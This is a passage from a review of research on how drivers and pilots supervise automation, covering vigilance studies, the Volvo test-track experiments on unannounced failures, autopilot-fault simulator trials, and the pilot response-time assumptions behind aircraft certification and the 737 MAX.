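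Wang and Zhou sampled over a thousand comparison episodes in which the car was closing on another vehicle, the automation stayed on and the driver did nothing. The clips contain no video of the driver, so researchers can't tell whether the driver was watching and rightly judged that the car would cope, or wasn't looking at all. The episodes therefore can't be used to calculate how often supervisors fail to step in, because researchers would need to know every occasion when someone should have stepped in.

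## Testing failures that come without a warning

On a test track, researchers stage the failures themselves, so they know exactly when a driver should have stepped in and can count the drivers who never react. That count matters most for failures that come with no alarm or takeover request.

A takeover request alerts the driver to a problem that the car will not solve. Without a request, the driver has to notice the problem, realise that the car will not respond, and then act. A takeover time measured from a request leaves out the first two steps, so it is a poor guide to how drivers will cope when no request comes.

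Pipkorn (2020) distinguishes two kinds of unannounced failure in *The automation effect*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. A system limitation is a situation the designers know the car can't handle, such as an object in the lane that its sensors aren't designed to detect. In a silent failure, the car fails at something it was designed to do, for example by drifting out of a clearly marked lane. The owner's manual can describe the limitations, but nobody can tell drivers which silent failures to expect.

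### Missed faults in the laboratory

The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying missed signals because wartime radar operators were overlooking echoes on their screens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face, one small step every second, and press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps. There were 12 double jumps in each half-hour of a two-hour session. People missed about 15% of them in the first half-hour and a little over a quarter in each later half-hour. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention comes from this work, but people were still catching nearly three quarters of the jumps at the end of the session.

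In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 24 people three tasks from a simplified flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and watched engine gauges for faults. An automatic system also monitored the gauges and corrected most of the faults, and the participants had to catch those it missed. For some participants, the system's reliability was constant at either 87.5% or about 56%. For the others, it switched between the two every ten minutes. Participants with the varying system caught 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% for those with a constant system. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people did it very well with either kind of system.

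Even the more reliable system missed one fault in eight, far more than a modern car would. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) came closer to real supervision by making the automation fail only once in 30 minutes. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. People with several tasks also missed it more often when they had automation to rely on than when they watched the gauges unaided. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the work by hand.

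### Is complacency a fault?

Researchers usually attribute these results to complacency, meaning that people check an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants. But many experiments infer complacency from missed or slow detections without measuring how often people check.

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to this inference in *Attention and Complacency*. An operator with three tasks has to look away from the gauges sometimes, so even the best schedule of glances will miss some faults. If each fault shows for 10 seconds and the operator checks the gauges every 20 seconds, the operator will miss half of the faults. Checking more often might still be a mistake if the faults are rare and harmless and the other tasks are urgent. To establish complacency, a researcher would have to work out the best rate of checking and show that people check less often than that.

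The objection is a fair criticism of the laboratory evidence, since people with only one task monitor well. It is less convincing as a defence of drivers in partially automated (Level 2) cars, who seldom have another task worth risking a crash for. Still, a driver's glances at the road will rarely reveal a failure, so drivers have little reason, from experience, to keep looking.

Both sides of this dispute attribute missed failures to where people direct their attention. If that were the only cause, making drivers look at the road would prevent these misses.

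### The Volvo experiments

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this on a track in Sweden in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). Their 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving or as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of a car that followed another along a rural road at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. For 30 minutes, the car steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved aside to reveal either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane, about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. Drivers could have glimpsed the object from a crest several seconds earlier, before the lead car hid it again.

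The first of three experiments had no reminders. The researchers told 30 drivers to supervise the car, keep their hands off the wheel and not use a phone. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, and the longest glance lasted almost 40 seconds. One driver was asleep when the object appeared. In this experiment the car braked by itself two seconds before it would have hit the object, so nobody knows how many of the 30 would have crashed. Only one driver had started to steer by the time the car braked.

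In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The 16 drivers in the second experiment read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their own responsibility. A message appeared on the instrument panel if they looked away for more than 3.4 seconds at a time, or for most of a 12-second period. The 60 drivers in the third experiment had half an hour of training, most of them in a classroom between a day and two weeks beforehand. It stated explicitly that the car did not detect objects on the road, and included videos of situations where the driver would have to act. These drivers got similar attention reminders, and half of them were also reminded whenever they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds.

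| Instructions and reminders | Object | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual; attention reminders | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training; attention reminders | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Training; attention reminders | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training; attention and hands-on-wheel reminders | Car | 5 of 15 |
| Training; attention and hands-on-wheel reminders | Bag | 4 of 15 |

Altogether, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. With a sample this size, the true rate for similar drivers could be from about 19% to 39%, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Some drivers said afterwards that hitting the object in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous. But the crash rate was almost the same for the inflatable car (27%) as for the bag (28%), so the drivers were probably not just deciding that a bag was safe to run over.

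The reminders did improve the behavior they targeted. Between 15 and 10 seconds before reaching the object, drivers looked at the road 76% of the time in the first experiment and 93% in the later two. In the second experiment, no driver looked away for more than eight seconds at a time. Of the 30 drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel, 28 were doing so as they approached the object. Better instructions may explain part of the improvement, because the researchers changed the instructions and the reminders together.

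Reminders could still prevent other kinds of accident. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its backup driver was watching television on a phone. The Volvo experiments can't show how many crashes the reminders prevented, because they had no group that drove without either reminders or automatic braking.

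### Seeing the object and waiting for the car

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the object but expects the car to avoid it. One driver who hit the bag said, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, and the others rated it at 3.8.

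The drivers in the third experiment had learned in training that the car would not detect such objects, but then watched it drive without a mistake for half an hour. One driver had expected it to cope with an obstacle because it had kept braking for the lead car. The inference is natural, but detecting a moving car and a stationary object can be very different problems for the sensors. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust gained from using the car may override what people learned beforehand.

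A mishap during the drive did not reliably change the expectation either. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. The car steered back after 8 to 18 seconds, which may have taught them that it could correct its own mistakes. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 drivers hit the bag.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) examined the order of the drivers' reactions. They reviewed the videos of the same 76 people and noted when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. They then compared drivers who had reported high trust with those who had reported low trust, leaving out four in the middle.

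| Median time before reaching the object | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Looked surprised | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Put hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Started to steer | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |
| **Crashed** | **21 of 46** | **0 of 26** |

The trusting drivers were slower to act but not generally slower to notice that something was happening, since both groups looked surprised at about the same time. They steered 0.8 seconds later, in which time a car at 70 km/h travels about 16 metres. Among the 21 drivers who crashed, a third never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

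The lead car began to swerve about 3.5 seconds before the participant's car reached the object, and the typical high-trust driver started steering about 2.4 seconds after the swerve began. Nearly half of the high-trust drivers crashed, but takeover time alone would not have shown a problem, because 2.4 seconds is slightly faster than the average in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people who expect the car to brake let an obstacle grow larger in their field of view before they react. This would account for the delay, but the experiments did not test it against other explanations. A driver who gives the car a second to respond may be behaving reasonably if it has responded every time before. In the first experiment, the drivers who waited were right that the car would stop.

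There are two reasons to doubt that expectation explains all the crashes. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have affected their ratings. The evidence that they were all paying attention is also weaker than the main result suggests. All but one of the 76 had their eyes on the road in the last two seconds, but in the third experiment, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of the others. Ten of the 21 who crashed also said that they had not noticed the object until the lead car swerved, although the videos show them looking towards it when it first became visible. Some of these drivers probably noticed the object late and then lost more time waiting for the car to act.

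How drivers watched the road earlier in the drive also gave some indication of who would crash. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the whole drive for 54 of the participants. Crashes were more common among drivers who looked at the road too little, kept their gaze unusually fixed on the centre of the road, or were slow to look up after a reminder. An algorithm combining these signs was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed, but the researchers developed it using the same 54 people, so it may do less well with others. The result still suggests that a car should record how long the driver takes to look up after each reminder, instead of treating the problem as solved once they do. A driver with an unusually fixed gaze might never trigger a reminder.

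### Do hands on the wheel help?

Keeping hands on the wheel is a common requirement in partially automated cars. When Pipkorn and colleagues were writing, European rules required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and an audible one after 30 seconds, while most US states did not specifically prohibit driving hands-free. In the third Volvo experiment, drivers who had to hold the wheel started steering 1.3 seconds before the object, and those who did not have to hold it started at 1.6 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. The time needed to reach for the wheel was evidently not what delayed most of the drivers.

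Nine of the 30 drivers with the hands-on-wheel rule crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it. The sample is too small to show that the rule has no effect, since the results are compatible with anything from a reduction in the crash rate of about 16 percentage points to an increase of about 29. But the nine crashes show that holding the wheel is far from sufficient to prevent crashes.

The hands-on-wheel rule may be more useful when the steering itself fails, because a driver holding the wheel can feel it turn the wrong way and may resist by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands on the wheel, and drivers then did better at correcting a lane drift that came without a warning. The Volvo drivers only had to rest their hands on the wheel. Making them contribute to the steering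 might keep them more involved, but the experiments did not test this.

Cars also have trouble detecting hands. Tesla drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained that the car told them to hold the wheel when their hands were already on it. One said the car registered no pressure from a resting hand. A sensor that measures force on the wheel can therefore annoy an attentive driver, and it can't detect whether a driver holding the wheel is waiting for the car to act.

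### The same event after a takeover request

The Volvo researchers later staged the same event with participants who did not have to supervise the car. The car issued a takeover request 18 or 9 seconds before it would have reached the object. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that none of these participants crashed, compared with 28% of the drivers who had been supervising and received no request.

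In a related experiment in *Automation Aftereffects* (2022), 17 drivers received a takeover request five or six seconds before the lead car moved aside to reveal roadworks. None hit a cone. This is weak evidence on its own because a failure rate of about 16% could still produce no failures among 17 people. The drivers also met the same roadworks three times, so they knew what might be coming.

The takeover request gave drivers more time and also made it clear that they had to drive. In the roadworks experiment, drivers had switched off the automation and were steering before the hazard came into view, so they had no reason to wait for the car to act. This may be why people who had been free to ignore the road did better than people who had been watching it. The comparison can't separate the effect of this clarity from that of the extra time, and the two groups also had different instructions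 and different systems.

A car can issue a takeover request only for a problem it has detected, so these requests are not a remedy for unannounced failures. If the car's sensors can't recognise a garbage bag, it will not issue a request 18 seconds before hitting one. The experiments suggest that designers should avoid systems that handle nearly everything but leave the driver responsible for the exceptions. Victor and colleagues similarly recommended either automation that does not rely on the driver at all, or assistance that leaves no doubt that the driver is in charge. Periodically returning to manual control may also keep the driver involved.

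### What drivers are told about the car

Unlike the Volvo experiments, *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) compared different descriptions of the same car. In this study for the US road safety agency, 96 members of the public from around Blacksburg, Virginia, drove a car that could steer and control its speed. For half of the drivers, the steering was good enough for most bends. For the others, the car wandered in its lane and needed help on bends. Independently of the steering quality, the researchers told half of the drivers that they would probably have to intervene, and the other half that they might have to in rare circumstances. Some people therefore drove a good car that they had been led to think was poor, or the reverse.

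Participants drove for about 45 minutes on public roads and then moved to a test track, where they texted, watched videos or simply drove at 40 mph. On their seventh run along the track, they faced a hazard without an alert. For half of them, a safety driver with hidden controls in the back seat steered the car across the lane marking. For the rest, the car ahead swerved aside to reveal another that had braked sharply to 20 mph.

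Drivers who had heard the more favourable description had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, both on public roads and just before the surprise, but this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval about one to nine). The actual quality of the steering had no significant effect on hands-off driving. Neither the description nor the steering quality significantly affected how quickly drivers dealt with the surprise. As in the Volvo experiments, a change in hand position did not measurably change how soon drivers responded.

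Thirteen of the 96 had not reacted after six seconds, when the experimenter stepped in. Russell and colleagues found that nearly all the drivers who failed to steer or brake promptly were attentive and watching how the car would respond. When the slow car appeared, several held off braking because they wanted to "see what the car would do". Waiting was more likely to work here than on the Volvo track, because the car's cruise control could slow down for a moving vehicle. But a driver who waits successfully here cannot easily know that the same car might ignore a stationary object.

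After the surprise, the odds of drivers keeping their hands off the wheel fell by about half, and drivers watching videos spent more time looking at the road. Their stated trust in the steering did not fall, even though some had just felt it take them out of the lane. Trust questionnaires may therefore miss changes in how people supervise. The researchers had told drivers to expect no more planned surprises, so the more careful behaviour is unlikely to be only a response to the test.

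### Scoring an unannounced failure

Many takeover trials exclude drivers who never respond, but Russell and colleagues kept the 13 who did not react in their analysis and treated their response times as at least six seconds. Statisticians call such observations censored, and standard survival analysis methods can combine them with exact response times.

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) staged silent steering failures of varying severity. Response times depended on the severity of the failure and how much else the driver had to think about. Their model, which also allows for variation between drivers and between occasions, predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. A trial with a single dramatic fault can't represent the whole range of failures, because a slow drift may go unnoticed for longer and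 still take the car out of its lane.

The Volvo experiments on supervised driving had no manual group for comparison, but most drivers avoided the object, so it was avoidable. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began to respond later and came closer to a collision when they were supervising than when they were driving. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard had fully developed, for example when a pedestrian was approaching the road. A supervisor who waits to see whether the car will slow down loses the time gained by acting early, and reminders to watch the road will not restore it.

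## Testing pilots: autopilot failures, surprise and lost practice

A driver who doubts what an automated car is doing can usually brake, but pilots have to keep flying the aircraft while they work out which of many possible faults they are facing. Switching off the wrong system can make matters worse. Pilots do have advantages over drivers, because they train for failures, fly airliners in pairs, and often have minutes to respond at cruising altitude.

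A single takeover time captures less of a pilot's response than of a driver's. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the US research organisation MITRE, describes a scheme by Curry and Gai that divides the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. A pilot may touch the controls quickly and still fail to identify or correct the problem.

### Flying or watching

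In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers disagreed about whether people notice a fault sooner when flying or when watching an autopilot fly. Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, describe evidence on both sides. In a simple tracking task, the goal was to keep an error on a display near zero, and the system suddenly began to respond differently. People using the control noticed the change within about a second, while people who were only watching took three to five times as long.

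Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found the opposite. Fifteen professional pilots made simulated landings in zero visibility. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's sideways path, its vertical path, both or neither. Pilots detected a fault significantly faster when it affected a path the autopilot was controlling, and the only faults they missed were in paths they were flying by hand. They also had the least work to do when they were only monitoring. (Gawron's review has this last result the wrong way round.)

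To find out why the results differed, Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, had five student pilots follow a moving target on a screen with a cursor. In some trials they steered the cursor themselves, and in others they watched a simulated autopilot steer it. From time to time the cursor became harder to control, because moving the stick mainly changed its acceleration instead of its speed. The students pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If they hadn't pulled it within six seconds, the system returned to normal and the researchers counted the change as missed.

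All five students detected the changes faster when they were steering, but they also missed more. By my reading of the tabulated scores, 

they caught about 48% of the changes when steering and 69% when watching, with slightly more false alarms when watching. Wickens and Kessel call the difference in accuracy slight because their measure allows for false alarms. Five students are a very small sample, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. A student who was steering had to move the stick faster to keep up after a change, and could feel this within a second or two. Those corrections also reduced the error on the screen. If the student did not notice the new feel of the stick at once, there was less left to see.

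The faults in Ephrath and Curry's landings were slow drifts away from the correct path. The aircraft still responded normally to its controls, so flying by hand gave pilots more work without the extra cue of a change in that response. Wickens and Kessel thought this could explain the conflict.

Later experiments that Gawron reviews complicate the explanation. When Kessel and Wickens removed the stick's resistance, detection did not get worse, contrary to their expectation. People may have relied on the movement of their hands more than on the force. In another experiment, mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting faults while monitoring, and a second tracking task made them worse at it while steering. Rouse concluded in 1981 that controlling helps when it provides useful cues and leaves enough spare attention to use them. This fits most of the results, and it means a trial with only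 one type of fault cannot show whether pilots in general should fly or watch.

Detection also depends on how visible the fault is. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues in which the autopilot failed during the final approach. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but 5 of 216 in which it steered slowly off course. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect that the autopilot had stopped and 7.2 seconds to detect that it was steering off course. An autopilot that stops working may leave the aircraft on course for a while, so pilots have little to notice.

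### Autopilot faults in a light aircraft

The most detailed measurements of pilots' responses to autopilot faults come from two experiments for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In *Automation in General Aviation*, Beringer and Harris (1997) used a simulator without motion, set up as a Piper Malibu, a single-engine light aircraft. Each pilot flew alone for a little over an hour, mostly on autopilot, and met four faults about 15 minutes apart. The researchers had told the pilots that the study was about routine autopilot use.

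Twenty-nine pilots took part in the first experiment. Three of the autopilot faults were a roll at 6 degrees per second, a roll at 1 degree per second and a pitch at only 0.2 degrees per second. The remedy was to disconnect the autopilot. Some pilots did so immediately, while others first tried to overpower it or fly through the problem with it still engaged.

| Fault | Mean time to disconnect, if done straight away | Mean time to disconnect, if overriding first |
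|---|---|---|
| Roll at 6° per second | 5.9 s | 26.3 s |
| Roll at 1° per second | 11.7 s | 37.5 s |
| Pitch at 0.2° per second | 17.7 s | 46.2 s |

The averages for the slow pitch fault leave out three pilots who never worked out what was wrong and flew by hand against an autopilot that was still on.

These times reflect the pilots' strategy as well as their alertness. A pilot who overrode the autopilot had often taken control long before disconnecting it, and only one pilot exceeded 60 degrees of bank. Some pilots had practical reasons to delay disconnecting. An owner may want to observe the fault to help the repair technician, and some organisations prefer pilots to work with the autopilot when a fault seems mild.

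Pilots with more training did not disconnect sooner. In the slower roll fault, those who overrode the autopilot reported nearly twice as much recent instruction and simulated instrument flying as those who disconnected immediately. Four of the five FAA pilots in the sample overrode it. Pilots who had experienced an autopilot failure more recently tended to respond faster to three of the four faults. Practice with the failure itself may help more than general flying practice, although these are correlations in a small group.

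### When the first response is not enough

The fourth fault in the first experiment was a runaway of the pitch trim, a small adjustable surface on the tail that saves the pilot from constantly pushing or pulling on the controls. A motor drove the trim steadily towards nose-up. The autopilot initially hid the problem by countering the trim and holding the nose level. The motor stopped while the pilot held down the disconnect button, but to end the fault, the pilot had to pull a circuit breaker.

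Pilots took a median of 6.9 seconds to respond to the runaway and 23.5 seconds to pull the breaker. Only three held the button down and then pulled the breaker, which the researchers considered the best response. Two pilots never heard the warning tone, possibly because they had lost some high-frequency hearing.

In the second experiment, Beringer and Harris made the trim run nose-down, which is more dangerous because the aircraft dives and gains speed. They also added a violent roll, a pitch fault and a failed attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level. The autopilot followed the false indication and banked the aircraft. Twenty-four pilots took part, including some from the first experiment nine months earlier.

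| Fault | Median time to first response | Median time to the remedy or full diagnosis | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll at 12–15° per second | 3.1 s | 3.1 s | 42.8 s |
| Pitch at 0.2° per second | 12.5 s | 15.4 s | 73.7 s |
| Failed attitude indicator | 34.8 s | 39.6 s | 264.6 s |
| Trim running nose-down | 6.1 s | 16.1 s | 160 s |

For the failed indicator, the first time is when pilots recognised the general problem, and the second is when they identified which instrument had failed. On average, they levelled the wings after 22 seconds, before they had a diagnosis. They could do this partly because they could see a faint horizon between two layers of cloud. Inside cloud, they would first have had to find out which instrument to believe.

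Thirteen of the 24 pilots did not recover from the nose-down trim. The researchers froze the simulator when the aircraft flew too fast or was still descending steeply within 100 feet of the ground. With a sample this small, the true failure rate among similar pilots could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. A warning tone made no apparent difference, since seven of the failures happened with the tone and six without it.

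The median first response to this fault was about as quick as for the nose-up runaway, so takeover time alone would not show that half the pilots would lose the aircraft. In one typical failure on an approach, the trial ended about 18 seconds after the fault began. The median pilot needed 16 seconds to reach the circuit breaker. A pilot who pressed the disconnect button early and let go had technically taken over, but the trim would have kept running.

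Half of the pilots held an airline transport licence, the highest grade, and half were instructors. But a median of three years had passed since their autopilot training, and 64% had not flown with an autopilot for more than six months. The simulation was also deliberately harsh, because the real autopilot it imitated disconnects itself when the trim runs away. Some other models do not. The failure rate is therefore better evidence about autopilots without that protection than about the Malibu's own, and it supports Bainbridge's argument that a machine should respond automatically when a fault leaves a person too little time to do so.

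### Expected and unexpected emergencies

Airline pilots practise failures much more often than most private pilots, but they usually know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams tested how much that advance knowledge matters in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from routine training: a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle; a sudden change of wind near the ground; and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the emergencies both as presented in training and in less predictable circumstances.

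The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the events in their familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same events came unexpectedly. Casner and colleagues suspected that training had taught pilots how to respond but had given them little practice in recognising when they needed to. Their experiment cannot fully separate the effect of surprise from that of the unfamiliar setting, but a real emergency usually involves both.

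Landman and colleagues studied surprise more directly in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Twenty airline pilots recovered from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. When surprised, they had more difficulty following the recovery procedure, even though they knew it. In this research, surprise means that events contradict what a person expected. It differs from startle, a brief physical reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. A pilot can be surprised without being startled, for instance by noticing that the airspeed has been falling for a minute.

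Expectation also affects what pilots look at before anything goes wrong. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight with several difficult situations involving the automation. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude far more than the displays showing which mode the automation was in. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Some looked at the mode displays without working out what they meant for the flight.

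This is a reasonable way to divide attention as long as the automation does what the pilot expects, because speed and altitude show where the aircraft is going. But they reveal a wrong mode only after the aircraft has begun to respond to it. The mode display could have warned the pilot earlier, but only if the pilot understood it, so getting people to look in the right direction would solve only part of the problem, as on the Volvo test track.

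These samples are small. Simulator pilots, like participants in driving trials, also have some reason to expect trouble, so surprise is probably stronger in real flights.

### Which skills fade

Bainbridge expected physical control skills to deteriorate when an operator stopped using them. Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler tested a similar idea in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation while the researchers graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about.

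The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without a map display, some lost track of where they were or which navigational step came next, and some struggled to recognise failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

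The result counts against Bainbridge's claim about physical skill, at least for the amount of disuse found in airline flying. It supports her separate claim that people can retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. One of her remedies, a short session of hand-flying in every shift, might therefore preserve only the skill that least needs practice, unless the pilot also navigates and diagnoses faults without assistance.

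The study could not measure decay directly because it did not test the same pilots before and after a long period without practice. Airline pilots also still fly some of each trip by hand, especially around take-off and landing, which may be enough to maintain the skill, whereas an operator who never touched the controls might lose it. The link with mind-wandering is only a correlation, and pilots who find navigation difficult may differ from the others in many ways.

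Bainbridge also worried about a later generation that had never worked by hand. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, found some laboratory support for this concern. Eighteen people either controlled a tracking task or monitored it. Those who had learned by controlling were better at detecting faults when they later monitored, but monitoring first gave no advantage when people moved to controlling. The tracking task is far simpler than flying, but the result suggests that manual practice can improve supervision even if the supervisor never has to take over.

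### The seconds that certification assumes

Before an autopilot enters service, the manufacturer must show that the aircraft will stay within safe limits if the autopilot fails and the pilot responds after a set delay. A test pilot introduces the fault, waits for the required time and then recovers the aircraft. A longer delay makes the test harder to pass.

For light aircraft at the time of Beringer and Harris's experiments, the usual delay in tests was three seconds after the pilot recognised the fault, or one second during an automatic approach. Testers commonly allowed another second for recognising an obvious fault, for a total of four seconds in cruise. The aircraft was not allowed to bank more than 60 degrees in that time. An autopilot that rolls a level aircraft at a steady 15 degrees per second reaches that limit in four seconds. If regulators assumed nine seconds instead, the fastest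 permissible roll would be 60/9, or about 6.7 degrees per second, unless the autopilot could detect the fault and disconnect itself.

The four seconds were nearly enough for the most obvious fault in the experiments, a violent roll. Every pilot responded to it within 4.9 seconds, and most steered against the roll before or as they disconnected the autopilot. The maximum bank averaged 38 degrees. For the more moderate roll in the first experiment, even pilots who disconnected the autopilot straight away took 5.9 seconds on average. Beringer and Harris calculated that a nine-second allowance would cover 90% of pilots, but they appear to have counted only those who disconnected straight away. Of all 29 pilots, half had disconnected within eight seconds and 69% within 13.

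The rule has another weakness when faults are subtle. A pitch fault of 0.2 degrees per second moves the nose only 0.6 degrees in three seconds, so an aircraft can easily pass a test that starts timing when the pilot recognises the fault. In the experiments, the delay came from recognising the fault. An autopilot could still fail the test if the pilot did not notice such a fault before the aircraft reached a limit, and the FAA's testers said they had rejected some autopilots for this reason.

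The experiments also did not support the shorter delay on approach, which regulators had justified by reasoning that pilots watch their instruments more closely then. Beringer and Harris found no significant difference between responses to the trim fault during approach and during climb, though their groups were small enough that they could have missed a modest difference. The origin of the standard delays is uncertain. Cooling and Herbers wrote in a 1983 article that no studies supported them, while FAA staff suggested that they came from tests of airline pilots at a US Air Force base in the 1960s.

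Similar figures remained in use for airliners. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by the aircraft manufacturers' association GAMA, says FAA guidance tells test pilots to allow at least one second to recognise a malfunction and one to three seconds to react. Manufacturers seem to have turned this into a design assumption that an ordinary pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, objected that test pilots, unlike pilots on routine flights, know which fault is coming and what to do about it. The panel found no studies supporting the times. Among the evidence against them, it cited Beringer and Harris and a 2013 experiment by Casner and colleagues, in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event.

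The four seconds assumed in certification looks especially short beside the ten seconds that UN rules require a Level 3 car to wait for its driver to respond. The comparison is not quite fair, since pilots are supposed to be monitoring the aircraft, while the driver may be reading. But a car that gets no response can stop itself, whereas the certification assumption covers cases where the aircraft depends on the pilot.

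### What the 737 MAX assumptions left out

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined these assumptions after two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), concerns MCAS, a function that automatically lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. If the sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily.

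Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise such a movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy control forces. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which included switching off the electric trim. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance.

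Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it produced the fault by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the false reading also set off the control-column shaker that warns of a stall, and made the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. The pilots in the simulator therefore had one problem to recognise, while the airline crews had several apparent problems at once and had to decide which procedure to follow first.

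The fault may also have been harder to recognise because it was intermittent. MCAS stopped when pilots used the electric trim switches and could start again five seconds later, so a crew might have thought they were solving the problem each time instead of recognising a continuous runaway. The NTSB did not test this explanation. Its main finding was that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses.

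Allowing more than four seconds would help a pilot who was slow to carry out the right procedure, but it might do little for one who had chosen the wrong one. The NTSB therefore set no new response time. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX with all the alerts that could accompany a fault, and to require the same of other airliner manufacturers. It also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. Two further recommendations called for design standards for systems that show pilots which action is most urgent, and then for a requirement to install such systems.

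A realistic trial under these recommendations would begin with the underlying failure, let every resulting alert appear, and use pilots who did not know what was coming. It would score whether they chose the right action and how soon they acted. Experimenters would still have to choose which failures to include, since an airliner has too many possible combinations of them to test.

### New rules and a single pilot in cruise

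Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification. According to GAMA, the law will bar the FAA from approving a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about pilots' response times. Manufacturers will have to base these assumptions on tests, analysis or other technical validation, and take account of the scientific consensus. The rule takes effect only after the FAA has issued regulations following an expert review, so the law did not immediately replace the old figures.

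GAMA's working group accepts that manufacturers may still start from standard times, but says they should validate those times with representative pilots and allow for surprise. That would be a considerable improvement on relying on test pilots. The group does not specify how many pilots a manufacturer must test or what share of them must respond in time.

Research on better alerts has moved slowly. Five years after the NTSB asked for design standards in this area, an October 2024 report to the FAA by an advisory subcommittee on human factors was still urging that a project on advanced alerting systems begin as soon as possible (FAA, 2024). The subcommittee expected the work to take several years and said experiments were urgently needed to establish how alerts can best direct a crew's attention and guide its response.

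Manufacturers have been interested in letting one pilot fly the cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded from a research project in 2025 that such flights could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The resting pilot would be further out of the loop than anyone in the experiments described here, and might have to wake up, return to the cockpit and understand a fault before helping. Until then, the pilot on duty would have to manage alone, with nobody else to notice a missed mode change or question a mistaken diagnosis.

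## Deciding how much of the task the human keeps

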